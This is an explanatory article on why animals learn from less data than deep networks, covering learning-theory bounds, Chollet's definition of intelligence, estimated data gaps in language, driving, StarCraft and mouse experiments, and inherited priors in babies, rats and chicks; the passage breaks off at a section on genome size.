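# Why animals and deep networks differ in data efficiency, built-in priors and use of external memory

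## What makes one learner more data-efficient than another?

Data efficiency, also called sample efficiency, is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. People and other animals often learn from little experience, while deep neural networks, the programs behind today's language models and image recognisers, usually need far more examples. A large language model is trained on vastly more words than a child hears. Researchers disagree about why. Evolution may have equipped animals with useful assumptions about the world. Bodies and senses may supply better data than text does. Brains may be larger than the networks they are compared with, spend more computation on each experience, or store it differently. People also learn from others who have already worked out much of what they need to know. Weighing these explanations requires a few ideas from learning theory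 that apply to both animals and networks.

### How a deep network learns

A deep network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. An image or a stretch of text enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results on. The last layer's numbers are the output. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. The training program measures the mismatch between the actual and desired outputs as a single number, the loss, and uses calculus to work out how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss. It then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss and moves on to the next batch of examples. One full pass over the training set is an epoch.

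Developers train most large models more than once. The first stage, pretraining, is general and usually uses very large amounts of text or images. A language model is pretrained to predict the next token, a unit of text roughly three quarters of an English word long. Developers can then train the same weights further on a much smaller set of examples from one task, or leave the weights alone and put a few examples in the model's input, which is called in-context learning. Either way, the model starts the task with what it learned in pretraining, much as an adult learning a new card game already knows about suits, turns and bluffing.

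### What a figure for data efficiency depends on

Any such figure depends on what one counts as experience, on the standard of success, and on where the count begins.

A learner's experience is hard to measure. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) distinguishes the number of unique tokens in a training set from the total number a model processes, which is the unique tokens multiplied by the number of epochs, or passes through the data. A model that makes ten passes over 100 million unique tokens processes a billion in total. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which up to four passes were nearly as good as fresh text, after which the gains fell quickly. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet suggests counting a repeat only while the learner still gets something from it. If a fast learner absorbs in ten steps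 what takes a slow one a hundred, he counts only ten steps for the fast learner, even if it goes through all hundred. Animal experience is harder to measure, because a child's hour can be counted in words heard, images on the retina or actions taken, and the comparison with a network depends on the unit.

Measured data efficiency also depends on the standard of success. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on computation. They penalised large weights much more heavily than usual and averaged the outputs of many separately trained networks. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of unlimitedly large networks, they estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to reach the same loss on unseen text. When they continued training an already pretrained model on mathematical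 text, their methods reduced the data needed by a factor of 17.5. Both figures describe gains from the same family of methods, but the training text, the measure of success and the starting model all differed. Comparisons across levels of skill are even less useful, since one learner can lead after a hundred examples and trail after a million. Chollet advises choosing a threshold that both learners can reach and comparing what each needed to get there.

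Data efficiency also depends on where the count starts. If a pretrained model learns to sort customer complaints from ten examples, we can count only those ten or add all of its pretraining data. If an adult learns the same job from the same ten examples, we can count only those ten, add a few decades of life, or also include whatever evolution contributed. Each count is legitimate and answers a different question, but it is a mistake to compare learners by counting only the ten examples for one and including what came before them for the other.

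### Inductive bias

Suppose a learner sees the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). The rule y = 2x fits all of them, and so does y = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), because the added product is zero at each point. But at x = 4, the first rule gives 8 and the second gives 14. The three points give no reason to prefer either rule, and infinitely many others fit just as well.

Most people would guess 8 for x = 4. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another when the data fit both. If the points do come from a straight line, a learner that favours straight lines can predict the fourth point correctly after three examples. A learner with no preference has to see the fourth point, and still can't predict the fifth. Much of the bias comes from the learner's prior, meaning what it already assumes or knows when a task begins, whether inherited or learned earlier.

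An inductive bias can rule out some solutions entirely or only favour some over others. A learner that can represent only straight lines will learn a linear relationship quickly but never learn a curved one. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) recommends a soft inductive bias, which allows every rule but penalises the complicated ones more. Wilson fitted polynomials containing powers of x up to the fifteenth, with a penalty that grew with the power, so that the fit used high powers only when the data required them. Across three problems of different complexity, and at every training set size he tried, this penalised polynomial did at least as well as both a simple quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of the same high order. At least in this small setting, a learner could learn efficiently from little data and still be flexible enough to fit complex patterns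 when given more.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved a set of results now called the no-free-lunch theorem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain it with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Someone has tasted six kinds and wants to predict whether the other two are tasty. Each is either tasty or not, so there are four possibilities for the pair. Any prediction is right about both bowls in one case, right about one bowl in two cases, and wrong about both in the last, so the average error is one half. A sensible learner therefore does no better on average than one that always predicts the opposite of the pattern so far.

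All learners make the same average number of errors on cases they have not seen, if the average gives equal weight to every possible way of labeling the cases.

Equal weights amount to assuming that the six bowls carry no information about the other two. Nobody could learn anything in such a world, so this result does not prove that all learners are equally good in the actual world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that Wolpert never justified the assumption. They still accept the weaker claim that any fixed procedure for drawing conclusions from data does badly in some situation where a different procedure does well. So every such procedure has an inductive bias, and none is universal.

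It also doesn't follow that each kind of problem needs its own specially built learner, as some people conclude, and there is decent evidence against it. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, observe that real datasets compress well, while almost all of the datasets in Wolpert's average are incompressible noise. They applied networks designed for images to tables of data, on airline delays for example, arranged as pictures, and could still prove that the networks generalised. Untrained language models with random weights also favoured simpler continuations of number sequences. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports a similar result on a small scale. On functions of seven yes-or-no inputs, networks beat chance when the target function was simple, even though average performance over all functions must equal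 chance. A general preference for simplicity therefore helps a learner somewhat in many domains, though it may still help much less than more specific assumptions could in any one of them.

### What a prior is worth in examples

We can quantify the value of a good prior, or at least a guarantee that depends on it. If a single rule is chosen before seeing the data and has a true error rate of e, the chance that it gets n independent examples right is (1 − e)^n, which is at most exp(−en). Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, sets exp(−en) equal to a small probability d and solves for e. If the rule fits all n examples, then with confidence 1 − d its error is at most ln(1/d)/n.

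Real learners choose among many rules, and with enough candidates a bad one will fit by luck. The remedy, which McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, sets out, is to ration the luck. Before seeing any data, give each rule h a prior weight P(h), so that the weights add up to no more than 1. Then allow each rule a probability of only d × P(h) of misleading the learner. The allowances together come to at most d. Putting d × P(h) in place of d in Langford's result gives the Occam bound. For a learner whose chosen rule h fits all n examples, with probability at least 1 − d,

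error of h ≤ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/d)) / n

Suppose the learner must achieve an error of at most 0.01, with d = 0.05. Then ln(1/d) is about 3. If the chosen rule had a prior of 2^−10, roughly one in a thousand, ln(1/P(h)) would be about 6.9, the sum would be 9.9, and the learner would need about 990 examples. If the rule had a prior of 2^−1000, ln(1/P(h)) would be about 693 and the learner would need about 69,600 examples. Each halving of the prior requires about 69 more examples. If the learner with the less probable rule stopped at 990 examples, it could guarantee only an error below about 0.7, whereas random guessing on a yes-or-no question has an expected error of 0.5.

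This is a guarantee, not a prediction of actual learning curves. The learner with the unlikely rule may well reach 1 per cent error long before example 69,600. The bound can far exceed the number of examples needed in practice. If every possible setting of a million 16-bit parameters has equal prior weight, the formula gives about 1.1 billion examples. Wilson argues that equal weights are the wrong prior for a trained network, because such networks compress into far fewer bits than they occupy. Bounds that use the compressed size are informative even for models with billions of parameters. The bound also requires independent examples, which Langford describes as the one assumption nobody can verify, but the successive moments of an animal's day are plainly not independent.

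Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, explains that the bound gives short rules good guarantees because there are few of them, not because simple rules are more likely to be true. Any other small set would do as well. A learner could pick a few long, complicated rules at random before seeing the data, and if one of them then fitted every example, the guarantee would be just as strong, but none of them would be likely to fit. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, shows that for priors in general, the guarantee holds whether or not the prior is true, but is weak if every rule with a large weight fits badly. So a prior saves data only if the few rules it favours include one that fits the world, and something has to cause that match.

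### Evolution and a lifetime

In animals, two processes can do this, on very different timescales. Over many generations, natural selection changes which genomes survive, and the genome together with normal development determines what is innate, meaning present without learning. Within a single lifetime, experience changes an animal's nervous system, and those changes die with the animal unless others have learned from it. In the Occam bound, evolution sets P(h) before the animal meets its first example, and experience during its lifetime supplies the n examples. If evolution raised the weight of a useful rule from 2^−1000 to 2^−10 in a lineage, each descendant would need about 68,600 fewer examples in the case above.

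Chollet notes, however, that evolution can pass on only information that affected survival or reproduction, and only about features of the world that remain stable for a very long time. How much information the genome can carry is a separate question.

Pretraining partly resembles both evolution and lifetime learning. It comes before the task and so sets the prior, as evolution does. But it adjusts weights directly on examples, as lifetime learning adjusts a nervous system, and it can store short-lived facts such as the name of the current finance minister. Comparing a child with a pretrained model on a new task therefore addresses a different question from comparing a newborn with a network of random weights. The Occam bound also requires the learner to fix its prior before it sees the n examples. If the pretraining text already contained the answers to a test, the bound's guarantee no longer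 holds, and the model may seem data-efficient because it is recalling those answers.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet built a definition of intelligence out of these pieces. His complaint in 2019 was that AI researchers measured skill at particular tasks, and that developers could "buy" as much skill as they liked with unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at acquiring skills. A chess program's strength shows nothing of the kind about the program, and the credit may belong to the people who wrote it. He proposed to measure the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills across some range of tasks, given its priors and its experience. Schematically, each task contributes

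skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the score is an average over the tasks, with more weight on those the assessor values.

These terms have exact definitions based on the shortest program that performs a task well enough. The learner's priors are the share of that program it already contains before training. Experience is the relevant information that training adds, counted at each step and only if it is new to the learner. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program still missing given both the untrained learner and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. The simplest rule that fits the training data can leave out information needed for new cases, so Occam's razor can mislead. In one of Chollet's examples, a learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits both points but fails on the next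 one, −0.1, which is "true". A learner that had stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have succeeded.

No general method exists for finding the length of the shortest program for a task, so the formula cannot be used to score a crow or a language model. In practice, it serves as a guide for comparing learners on the same range of tasks, at the same level of skill, and with their priors stated. Chollet did not present his definition of intelligence as the only correct one, and he notes that efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk might also matter. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient skill acquisition, but treats such efficiency as one manifestation of it.

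Chollet's measure of intelligence is awkward to apply to animals because it treats inherited knowledge and inherited ways of learning differently, and he admits that the line between them is subjective. Inherited knowledge, such as the assumption that objects persist when out of sight, counts against a learner. Inherited ways of learning do not, because he regards them as part of intelligence itself. He says the brain's machinery for navigation could be put in either category. A rat that learns a maze in a few runs is therefore highly intelligent if that machinery is a way of learning, but merely well supplied with knowledge if it is not.

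## How large is the data gap between animals and deep networks?

Most published comparisons are cruder than Chollet's formula. Each is a ratio between the amounts of one kind of experience that an animal and a network receive. These ratios range from under a hundred to several million, and much of that spread comes from choices about what to count.

### Words

The most often quoted comparison is about language. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) takes a million words a month as a rough upper bound on the speech around a child. That makes 60 million words by age five and a little over 200 million by age twenty. Someone who also reads two or three books a week for ten to fifteen years adds about 10 million words a year, for a total near 400 million. Where people speak little to children, a child may hear only 100,000 words a month, or 6 million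 by age five.

Frank put the training data of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) at 500 billion tokens and that of DeepMind's Chinchilla (2022) at a trillion. If each token counts as one word, GPT-3 was trained on about 1,250 times as many words as a twenty-year-old who reads a lot has taken in, and Chinchilla on about 170,000 times as many as a five-year-old who has heard little speech. Frank rounded this to a gap of three to five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

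Training sets have grown since then. The research organisation Epoch AI lists 30 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 4 models and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3, both from April 2025. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) reports 33 trillion for the larger of its two V4 models. At three quarters of a word per token, DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about 25 trillion words. A person who heard 2,000 words an hour for sixteen hours a day would need about two million years to hear them all. The ratio is now about 60,000 for Frank's reader, 400,000 for a five-year-old who hears a million words a month, and 4 million for a five-year-old who hears 100,000 a month.

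The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, puts the gap at "close to a million fold". His human figure is Frank's upper bound in another form. He assumes about 2,000 words an hour for sixteen waking hours a day, or 960,000 a month, and rounds the total to 200 million tokens by adulthood. His ratio is higher because he assumes that the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens would give a ratio of 50,000, and 200 trillion would give a million. The published training sets of 33 to 36 trillion give 165,000 to 180,000. One entry in Epoch AI's table, 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, would nearly support Patel's figure. But it is probably a rough estimate, since it is four times any other entry and more than six times the figure for the smaller model OpenAI released on the same day. A million may be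 right for training sets that companies keep secret, but the public evidence supports a ratio five or six times smaller.

None of these ratios measures data efficiency as the previous section defined it, because the learners don't reach the same level of skill. The amount of training text grew 33-fold in the four years between Chinchilla and DeepSeek-V4, but networks did not become 33 times worse at learning. Developers added text because performance kept improving. The word ratio reflects how much text they chose to use, not how little a network would need to match a five-year-old. Researchers can test the latter directly by training networks on child-sized amounts of text.

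### Driving, robots and StarCraft

Patel also compares how people and machines learn to drive. A teenager learns with about 20 hours of practice, and he estimates that even counting the teenager's sixteen years of earlier experience, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data. He doesn't show his working, but we can check the estimate roughly. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software, which at an average of 30 miles an hour is 330 million hours. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles on public roads, or about 7 million hours at the same speed. A sixteen-year-old has been awake for roughly 90,000 hours. Tesla's total is about 3,700 times that, in line with Patel's range, but Waymo's is only about 80 times.

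Neither fleet total equals the amount of training data, though. Many of Waymo's miles came after its cars could already drive themselves, so its total overstates what the system needed to learn. But that total also leaves out the billions of simulated miles Waymo trains on. The companies also need a system much safer than a teenager who has just passed a test. The most dramatic versions of this comparison ignore the teenager's childhood and count only the 20 hours of practice, which raises the ratios to about 17 million and 350,000.

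According to Patel, a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control in a few hours, whereas networks trained on millions of hours of demonstrations cannot yet perform complex, open-ended tasks with such robots. This comparison doesn't give a ratio of training times, because the networks have not yet matched the human operator's performance. It also favors the person, who already knows what a cup is and how to pour from it, and only has to learn how the controls move the arm. A network has to learn all of that from the demonstrations and whatever pretraining it had.

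The StarCraft comparison has better numbers. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. It began by imitating 971,000 human games, about 18 years of play at ten minutes a game. Twelve agents then played one another for 44 days and improved by reinforcement learning, which means learning from the rewards that follow one's own actions. Based on the training speed, they played for roughly 13,300 years in total. If a person needs 10,000 hours to reach the same league, which is probably an overestimate, that is a little over one year of non-stop play. The agents together therefore played about 12,000 times as much as the person. Each agent played only about 1,100 of those years, which lowers the ratio to about 1,000. The right figure is somewhere in between, since each agent also benefited from opponents that had become strong through their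 own training.

### Mice in a labyrinth and mice at a wheel

Mice can also learn quickly. Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, connected a mouse's home cage to a dark maze and left the animal alone overnight. The maze had 63 T-junctions and 64 dead ends, one of which had a water port. A nose poke released one drop, and then the port shut off for 90 seconds. Ten of the mice had gone without water for up to a day, but they had no sign that the maze contained any.

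All ten mice found the water port in under 2,000 seconds. Their wrong turns on the way from the entrance to the port then fell by a factor of about 2.7 for every ten drops of water, and late in the night about three quarters of these trips were perfect. When the experimenters rotated the maze 180 degrees, three of four trained mice still went to the correct port first, so they were not simply following a scent trail. Rosenberg and colleagues measured in bits how much the mice had learned, where one bit is the information in a single yes-or-no answer. A perfect trip requires the right choice among three options at six junctions, or 6 × log₂3 ≈ 9.5 bits, so the mice learned about ten bits from about ten rewards.

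Laboratory mice usually learn far more slowly. In *Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice*, Aguillon-Rodriguez, Angelaki and colleagues (2021) trained mice in seven laboratories to turn a small steering wheel according to which side of a screen showed a striped pattern. The rule contains one bit at most. Of 206 mice, 140 became proficient, after 10,800 trials on average. The fastest needed 1,000 trials and the slowest 43,000. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that mice need about 5,000 rewards to learn one bit in such a task, so by their figures the labyrinth mice learned 5,000 times as much per reward (they give 1,000 times in their abstract).

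Monkeys can learn just as slowly. In *Can Monkeys Choose Optimally When Faced with Noisy Stimuli and Unequal Rewards?*, a monkey new to the laboratory spent six weeks learning to hold its gaze and move its eyes on cue, then three months learning to report which way a cloud of dots was drifting. In *Neuronal selectivity for stimulus information determines prefrontal LFP gamma power*, three other monkeys trained on memory tasks for 8 to 16 months, and one still got only 62 per cent of trials right.

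Part of the slowness comes from the apparatus and the training schedule. In the wheel task, the mouse's head is held still, and the mouse must handle faint patterns as well as easy ones to count as proficient. Mice reached 80 per cent on the easy patterns after about 7,400 trials. Soma, Suematsu and Shimegi (2014) redesigned a similar task for freely moving rats in *Efficient training protocol for rapid learning*, and all the rats learned it within a week. In *Learning to learn*, six mice had about five days of preliminary training in a T-shaped maze, and each then learned at least one new visual rule in a single session.

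The labyrinth also suits mice unusually well, because they live in tunnels. All 19 mice that explored it, thirsty or not, had nearly identical turning habits, which made their search about twice as efficient as random wandering. Rosenberg and colleagues think these habits may be innate. Mice do not learn every maze quickly. In *Early Failures Benefit Subsequent Task Performance*, they took between 3 and 18 days to settle on the best route through a different maze, which had several correct routes and blocked passages.

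Counting only rewards also makes the labyrinth mice look more efficient than they are, because they learn between rewards. *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus* (Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly fast learning in a three-dimensional maze, and its modelling suggests that much of this learning happens before the first reward, while the animal builds a model of its surroundings. A mouse in the 2021 labyrinth made about 2,000 turning decisions an hour. If it learned ten bits in that hour, each bit took about 200 decisions, compared with 10,800 trials for one bit at the wheel. Counted this way, the difference shrinks from a factor of thousands to a factor of about fifty.

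### Networks on the animals' own tasks

Researchers have also trained networks on some of these tasks, and the results don't show a clear gap. In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) trained networks from scratch on the drifting dots. After about a million steps, the networks scored higher than any single frame of the video would allow, so they must have been combining evidence over time, as monkeys do. At 60 frames a second, a million steps is less than five hours of viewing. The monkey's three months of training probably included far more than that, but its trainers were also making the task harder as it improved. The networks also kept learning after five hours and, unlike the monkey, couldn't get thirsty or bored. *Encoding priors in the brain* (2021), which models the wheel task, predicts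 that an ordinary reinforcement-learning program would comfortably beat mice on it, partly because mice lose track of the goal in long trials. That prediction is about final accuracy, and the paper doesn't compare trial counts.

Networks do less well on tasks closer to an animal's natural life. In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) put eight mice in an arena where a robot chased them and blew air at them, and put reinforcement-learning agents in a simulated copy. Their final success rates were similar, with the mice reaching their goal uncaught on 86 per cent of runs and the agents on about 80 per cent. But the mice avoided the robot after a single blast, while the agents typically needed several. Han and colleagues attribute this difference to evolution. It may also reflect how the agents were rewarded, because they lost one point for a blast and gained one for reaching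 the goal, whereas a mouse may treat a pursuer as a threat to its life.

Standard networks fail to learn some tasks even after millions of trials. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning in 3D Visuospatial Tasks Through Human-Informed Curriculum Design* (2025) used a task from an earlier study of people. The learner looks at two objects from various viewpoints and decides whether they are the same. With trials in random order, a standard agent learned only the simplest version, which had six viewpoints. The experimenters stopped a run only when its score had not improved for at least 5 million trials.

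### Which ratios survive

| Comparison | Experience counted | Experience left out | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank's estimates for people and early models | 6 million to 400 million words; 500 billion to 1 trillion tokens | What people see, touch and do | 1,250 to 170,000 |
| The same people and DeepSeek-V4 | 6 million to 400 million words; about 25 trillion words | What people see, touch and do | 60,000 to 4 million |
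| Patel's estimate for an adult and a leading model | 200 million tokens; tens to hundreds of trillions | What people see, touch and do | Close to a million |
| Learning to drive | 90,000 waking hours, including practice; 7 million to 330 million hours on the road | Simulated driving | 80 to 3,700 |
| Operating a robot | A few hours; millions of hours of demonstrations | The operator's lifetime of using hands and tools | None, as networks lack the skill |
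| StarCraft II | 10,000 hours (assumed); 1,100 years per agent, 13,300 in total | The player's general knowledge; the human games AlphaStar imitated | 1,000 to 12,000 |
| Mice in the labyrinth and mice at the wheel | 10 rewards for 10 bits; 5,000 rewards for 1 bit | Unrewarded exploration; innate habits | 5,000 per reward, about 50 per decision |
| Drifting dots, monkey and network | Three months of training; under 5 hours of viewing | The monkey's preliminary training; the network's later training | Network probably faster |

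Most of the large ratios compare an experienced person with a network that starts with random weights or much less relevant experience. Counting the driver's childhood as experience cuts the driving ratio by a factor of about 4,500. The same correction would reduce the StarCraft ratio by less, because other games are the only part of childhood that resembles StarCraft. None of these ratios includes evolution's contribution, which nobody knows how to express in hours.

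Patel replies that even after pretraining, a model needs examples from hundreds of human experts for each professional skill, and it attempts each practice problem hundreds or thousands of times where a student would try it once or twice. This is a much fairer comparison, because both learners are already educated. But he offers no measurement of a person and a pretrained model learning the same new skill to the same standard, so he gives a reason to think models need more data, but no estimate yet of how much more.

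The language comparison has a different problem, because children aren't trained to predict the next token as models are. People are worse at it than even small, early language models, so on this measure no amount of human experience would be enough, and the gap would favor models. People learn from language how to understand others and get things done with words, which a model learns as a by-product of prediction. Frank adds that researchers usually test models on complex reasoning and children on simple tasks with plenty of help, so some of the apparent gap may come from the tests. He still expects a gap under matched tests, because human adults pass most of the tests given to models despite having heard and read far fewer words.

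The mouse results are a reason to be cautious about attributing these ratios to a better learning algorithm in the brain. Two groups of mice with much the same brains and evolutionary history differ by a factor of about 50 or 5,000, depending on the task and the unit. A thousandfold gap between a person and a network could therefore come from how well the task suits the learner, even if both learned in the same way.

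The language gap is the best supported of these comparisons, at least when measured in words. DeepSeek-V4 was trained on about 60,000 times as many words as even the keenest reader in Frank's estimates has encountered, and no plausible change to the human count would close that gap. As an estimate of relative data efficiency, 60,000 is probably too high, because the model also learned programming languages and specialist subjects that the reader never studied, and the reader learned from much besides words. Patel roughly estimates that the senses supply the equivalent of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which would reduce the ratio to the hundreds or low thousands. The corrected ratios for driving and StarCraft lie between about 80 and 12,000, with people still needing less data in both cases. There is no good evidence that animals need less experience than networks to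 learn simple laboratory rules, such as the one in the drifting-dots task.

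## What does an animal know before it has learned anything?

The ratios above leave out what an animal inherits. Many newborns have skills they have had no time to learn. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and a spider hatches ready to hunt. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) also describes deer mice that were raised by foster mothers of a related species but still dug burrows like those of their biological parents. These skills don't explain quick learning, though. Inherited traits would explain it only if they helped an animal learn more from later experience, as assumptions about objects or about which events go together might.

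### Core knowledge in babies

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that human babies inherit such assumptions. Her core knowledge proposal is that they are born with a handful of separate mental systems, each for one kind of thing, including objects, places, numbers and other agents. The object system leads babies to expect that a thing holds together, moves along an unbroken path and affects other things only by touching them. It includes no knowledge of cups or dogs, but a baby who already divides a scene into lasting objects has much less to work out from each glance.

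Much of the evidence comes from how long babies look at things, since they tend to look longer at what is new or unexpected. In 1983 Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod sliding back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. Once the babies lost interest, they saw either a complete rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. They looked longer at the two pieces, as if they had taken the half-hidden rod for a single object. In 1990 Alan Slater and colleagues ran a similar test on newborns, who looked longer at the complete rod, as if they had taken the half-hidden rod for two pieces. That suggests babies learn in their first few months that objects continue behind whatever hides them. But a later experiment found that newborns do see one rod when it moves differently, so poor eyesight may explain the earlier failure.

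Critics also object to the method. A longer look shows that a baby can tell two displays apart, but the baby may be responding only to an unfamiliar pattern of lines and movement.

Nativists and empiricists agree that genes supply priors of some kind. According to *Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025), nativists such as Spelke believe these priors are about particular subjects, like objects or number, while empiricists believe they are general and that experience supplies the rest. Noam Chomsky's proposal that children are born with a grammar is the best-known nativist claim about language.

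### What rats are ready to learn

A prior can also make some connections easier to learn than others. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave thirsty rats flavoured water from a spout that set off a flash and a click with each lick. They made some rats ill, with X-rays or a mild poison, and gave others electric shocks. Later they tested the flavour separately from the flash and click. The rats that had been ill avoided the flavour but not the flash and click, and the shocked rats did the reverse. Rats could therefore notice both cues, but they learned to connect each one with only one kind of harm.

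Psychologists call this prepared learning, and it lets an animal learn from much less data. A rat that feels sick has seen and heard thousands of things since its last meal, and it can ignore nearly all of them. Rats can connect a taste with sickness that begins hours later. But a rat will be slow to learn when a light does predict illness.

In 1982, Gary Gemberling and Michael Domjan found that one-day-old rats, like adults, connected taste with illness and the texture of a surface with shock. Adult rats might have learned from past meals that food can upset the stomach, but one-day-old rats had little time to learn this, so the result is some of the best evidence for an innate prior.

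### Chicks raised with a single object

Researchers can raise a chick in an empty white box to see what it works out for itself, which nobody can do with a human baby. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* explains that primates, rodents and pigeons need a parent, so they see at least one complicated object from birth. A chick can walk on its first day and needs no parent.

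*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes how the psychologist Justin Wood hatched chicks in darkness and put each one alone in a white chamber with a screen at either end. For the first week, the only object the chick saw was a virtual one on a screen, rocking back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks imprint, meaning they become attached to a conspicuous thing they see early in life and stay close to it. In the second week, Wood showed the familiar object on one screen and an unfamiliar one on the other, and measured where the chick spent its time. He showed the familiar object from twelve ranges of viewpoint, eleven of them new to the chick. On most trials, the unfamiliar object was a closer match, pixel for pixel, to what the chick had seen before.

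Even so, 87 per cent of the chicks recognised their object across the new views. Wood concluded at the time that the newborn brain has built-in machinery for recognising objects from any angle.

Other experiments show that chicks also need the right visual experience to recognise objects. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks recognised objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. Chicks recognise objects poorly if the first object they see moves too fast or too jerkily.

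The best evidence for innate knowledge in chicks concerns object permanence, the expectation that a hidden object still exists. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) reports an experiment in which some chicks were raised in a world where this was true and others in a world where it was false. Both groups behaved as if it were true, though a learner that only fitted its experience should have picked up the false rule in the second world. The paper concludes that the expectation develops before hatching and resists contrary evidence, as Spelke would predict. Pandey, Lee and colleagues, however, list object permanence among the abilities that require experience of slow, smooth motion. The two claims are compatible if a chick needs such experience to form a clear impression of an object, but not to expect the object to last.

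### Networks raised on the same views

Comparisons between animals and networks usually mix up differences in the learner with differences in its experience. The chick chambers are simple enough to copy in a video game engine, so researchers can give networks roughly the same experience as the chicks.

Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, put 312 simulated agents into a virtual copy of the chamber. Each agent was controlled by a small neural network, could move and turn, and learned by reinforcement over a million time steps. Every chick had imprinted, but only 37 per cent of the agents did, and only 5 per cent learned to recognise the object from new angles. Another 21 per cent preferred the wrong object, which looked more like what they had seen. The agents were at a disadvantage, however, because they were rewarded for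 novelty, whereas an imprinted chick seeks out what is familiar. Some of the gap may therefore come from what the agents were rewarded for rather than from how well they learned.

Pandey, Lee and colleagues removed that problem by not letting the learner choose its movements. They recorded what a programmed agent saw as it wandered round the virtual chamber and trained networks on those images, without labels. To measure what the networks had learned, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two objects using the networks' outputs, and tested it on views it had not been trained on. Across five training methods, the networks scored between 68.5 and 82.6 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

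These were convolutional networks, whose design already assumes that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in the image. That assumption helps a good deal even before training. An untrained 34-layer network scored 76.1 per cent, and an untrained 10-layer network scored 60.1. Training with the best method raised the 10-layer network's score to 88.9 per cent. Transformers, which lack this assumption, also matched or exceeded the chicks after learning to give similar outputs for images seen close together in time. On this evidence, Wood and his colleagues withdrew his original conclusion and now think the newborn brain needs only "generic temporal learning machinery" to do what the chicks did.

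The networks had some help that the chicks did not, because the classifier learned from labelled pictures of both objects. In a stricter test without labels, the convolutional network and most of the transformers still showed greater familiarity with their own object, but for the convolutional network the difference was only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

The amount of experience is also hard to compare. The largest training set held 80,000 images. Pandey, Lee and colleagues estimate that a chick takes in ten images a second. At that rate it would see 80,000 images in about four hours of its life, including sleep, and about 3 million in its first week. The networks therefore did very well for the number of unique images they were given. But they went through each image 100 times, which for the largest set meant 8 million viewings, more than a chick gets in a week.

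In a 2025 follow-up, Pandey, Wood and Wood tested whether networks would also learn to sort new objects by shape. Untrained transformers sorted them by colour, but after training on simulated views of one object, all but the smallest sorted them by shape. The transformers failed when the experimenters shuffled the order of the images, and mostly failed when the agent couldn't turn its head or move smoothly from place to place. Convolutional networks failed only when the images were shuffled. They had the better prior and needed less varied experience, which directly demonstrates the trade-off described by the Occam bound.

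The transformers learned shape only if something weakened the colour in their training images. Software that randomly changed or removed colours did this, and so did an artificial retina that detected colour only near its centre, as human eyes mostly do. An eye can therefore provide a useful prior even if the brain contains no knowledge of shape. It is less clear how chicks manage this, because their retinas contain more cones, the colour receptors, than rods.

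These experiments refute one argument for innate object knowledge, that a newborn sees too little to learn from. They don't prove that chicks learn to recognise objects the way networks do, or explain why chicks ignore evidence against object permanence. Another possibility, between learning and inheritance, is that the visual system learns from signals the animal's own body produces before it first opens its eyes. Waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina before birth or hatching, and simulations suggest that such waves could train a general-purpose network into something like a convolutional one.

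### Fitting a brain into 750 megabytes

If animals inherit priors, the genome has to carry them, and it is small. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to encode, so the total is about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

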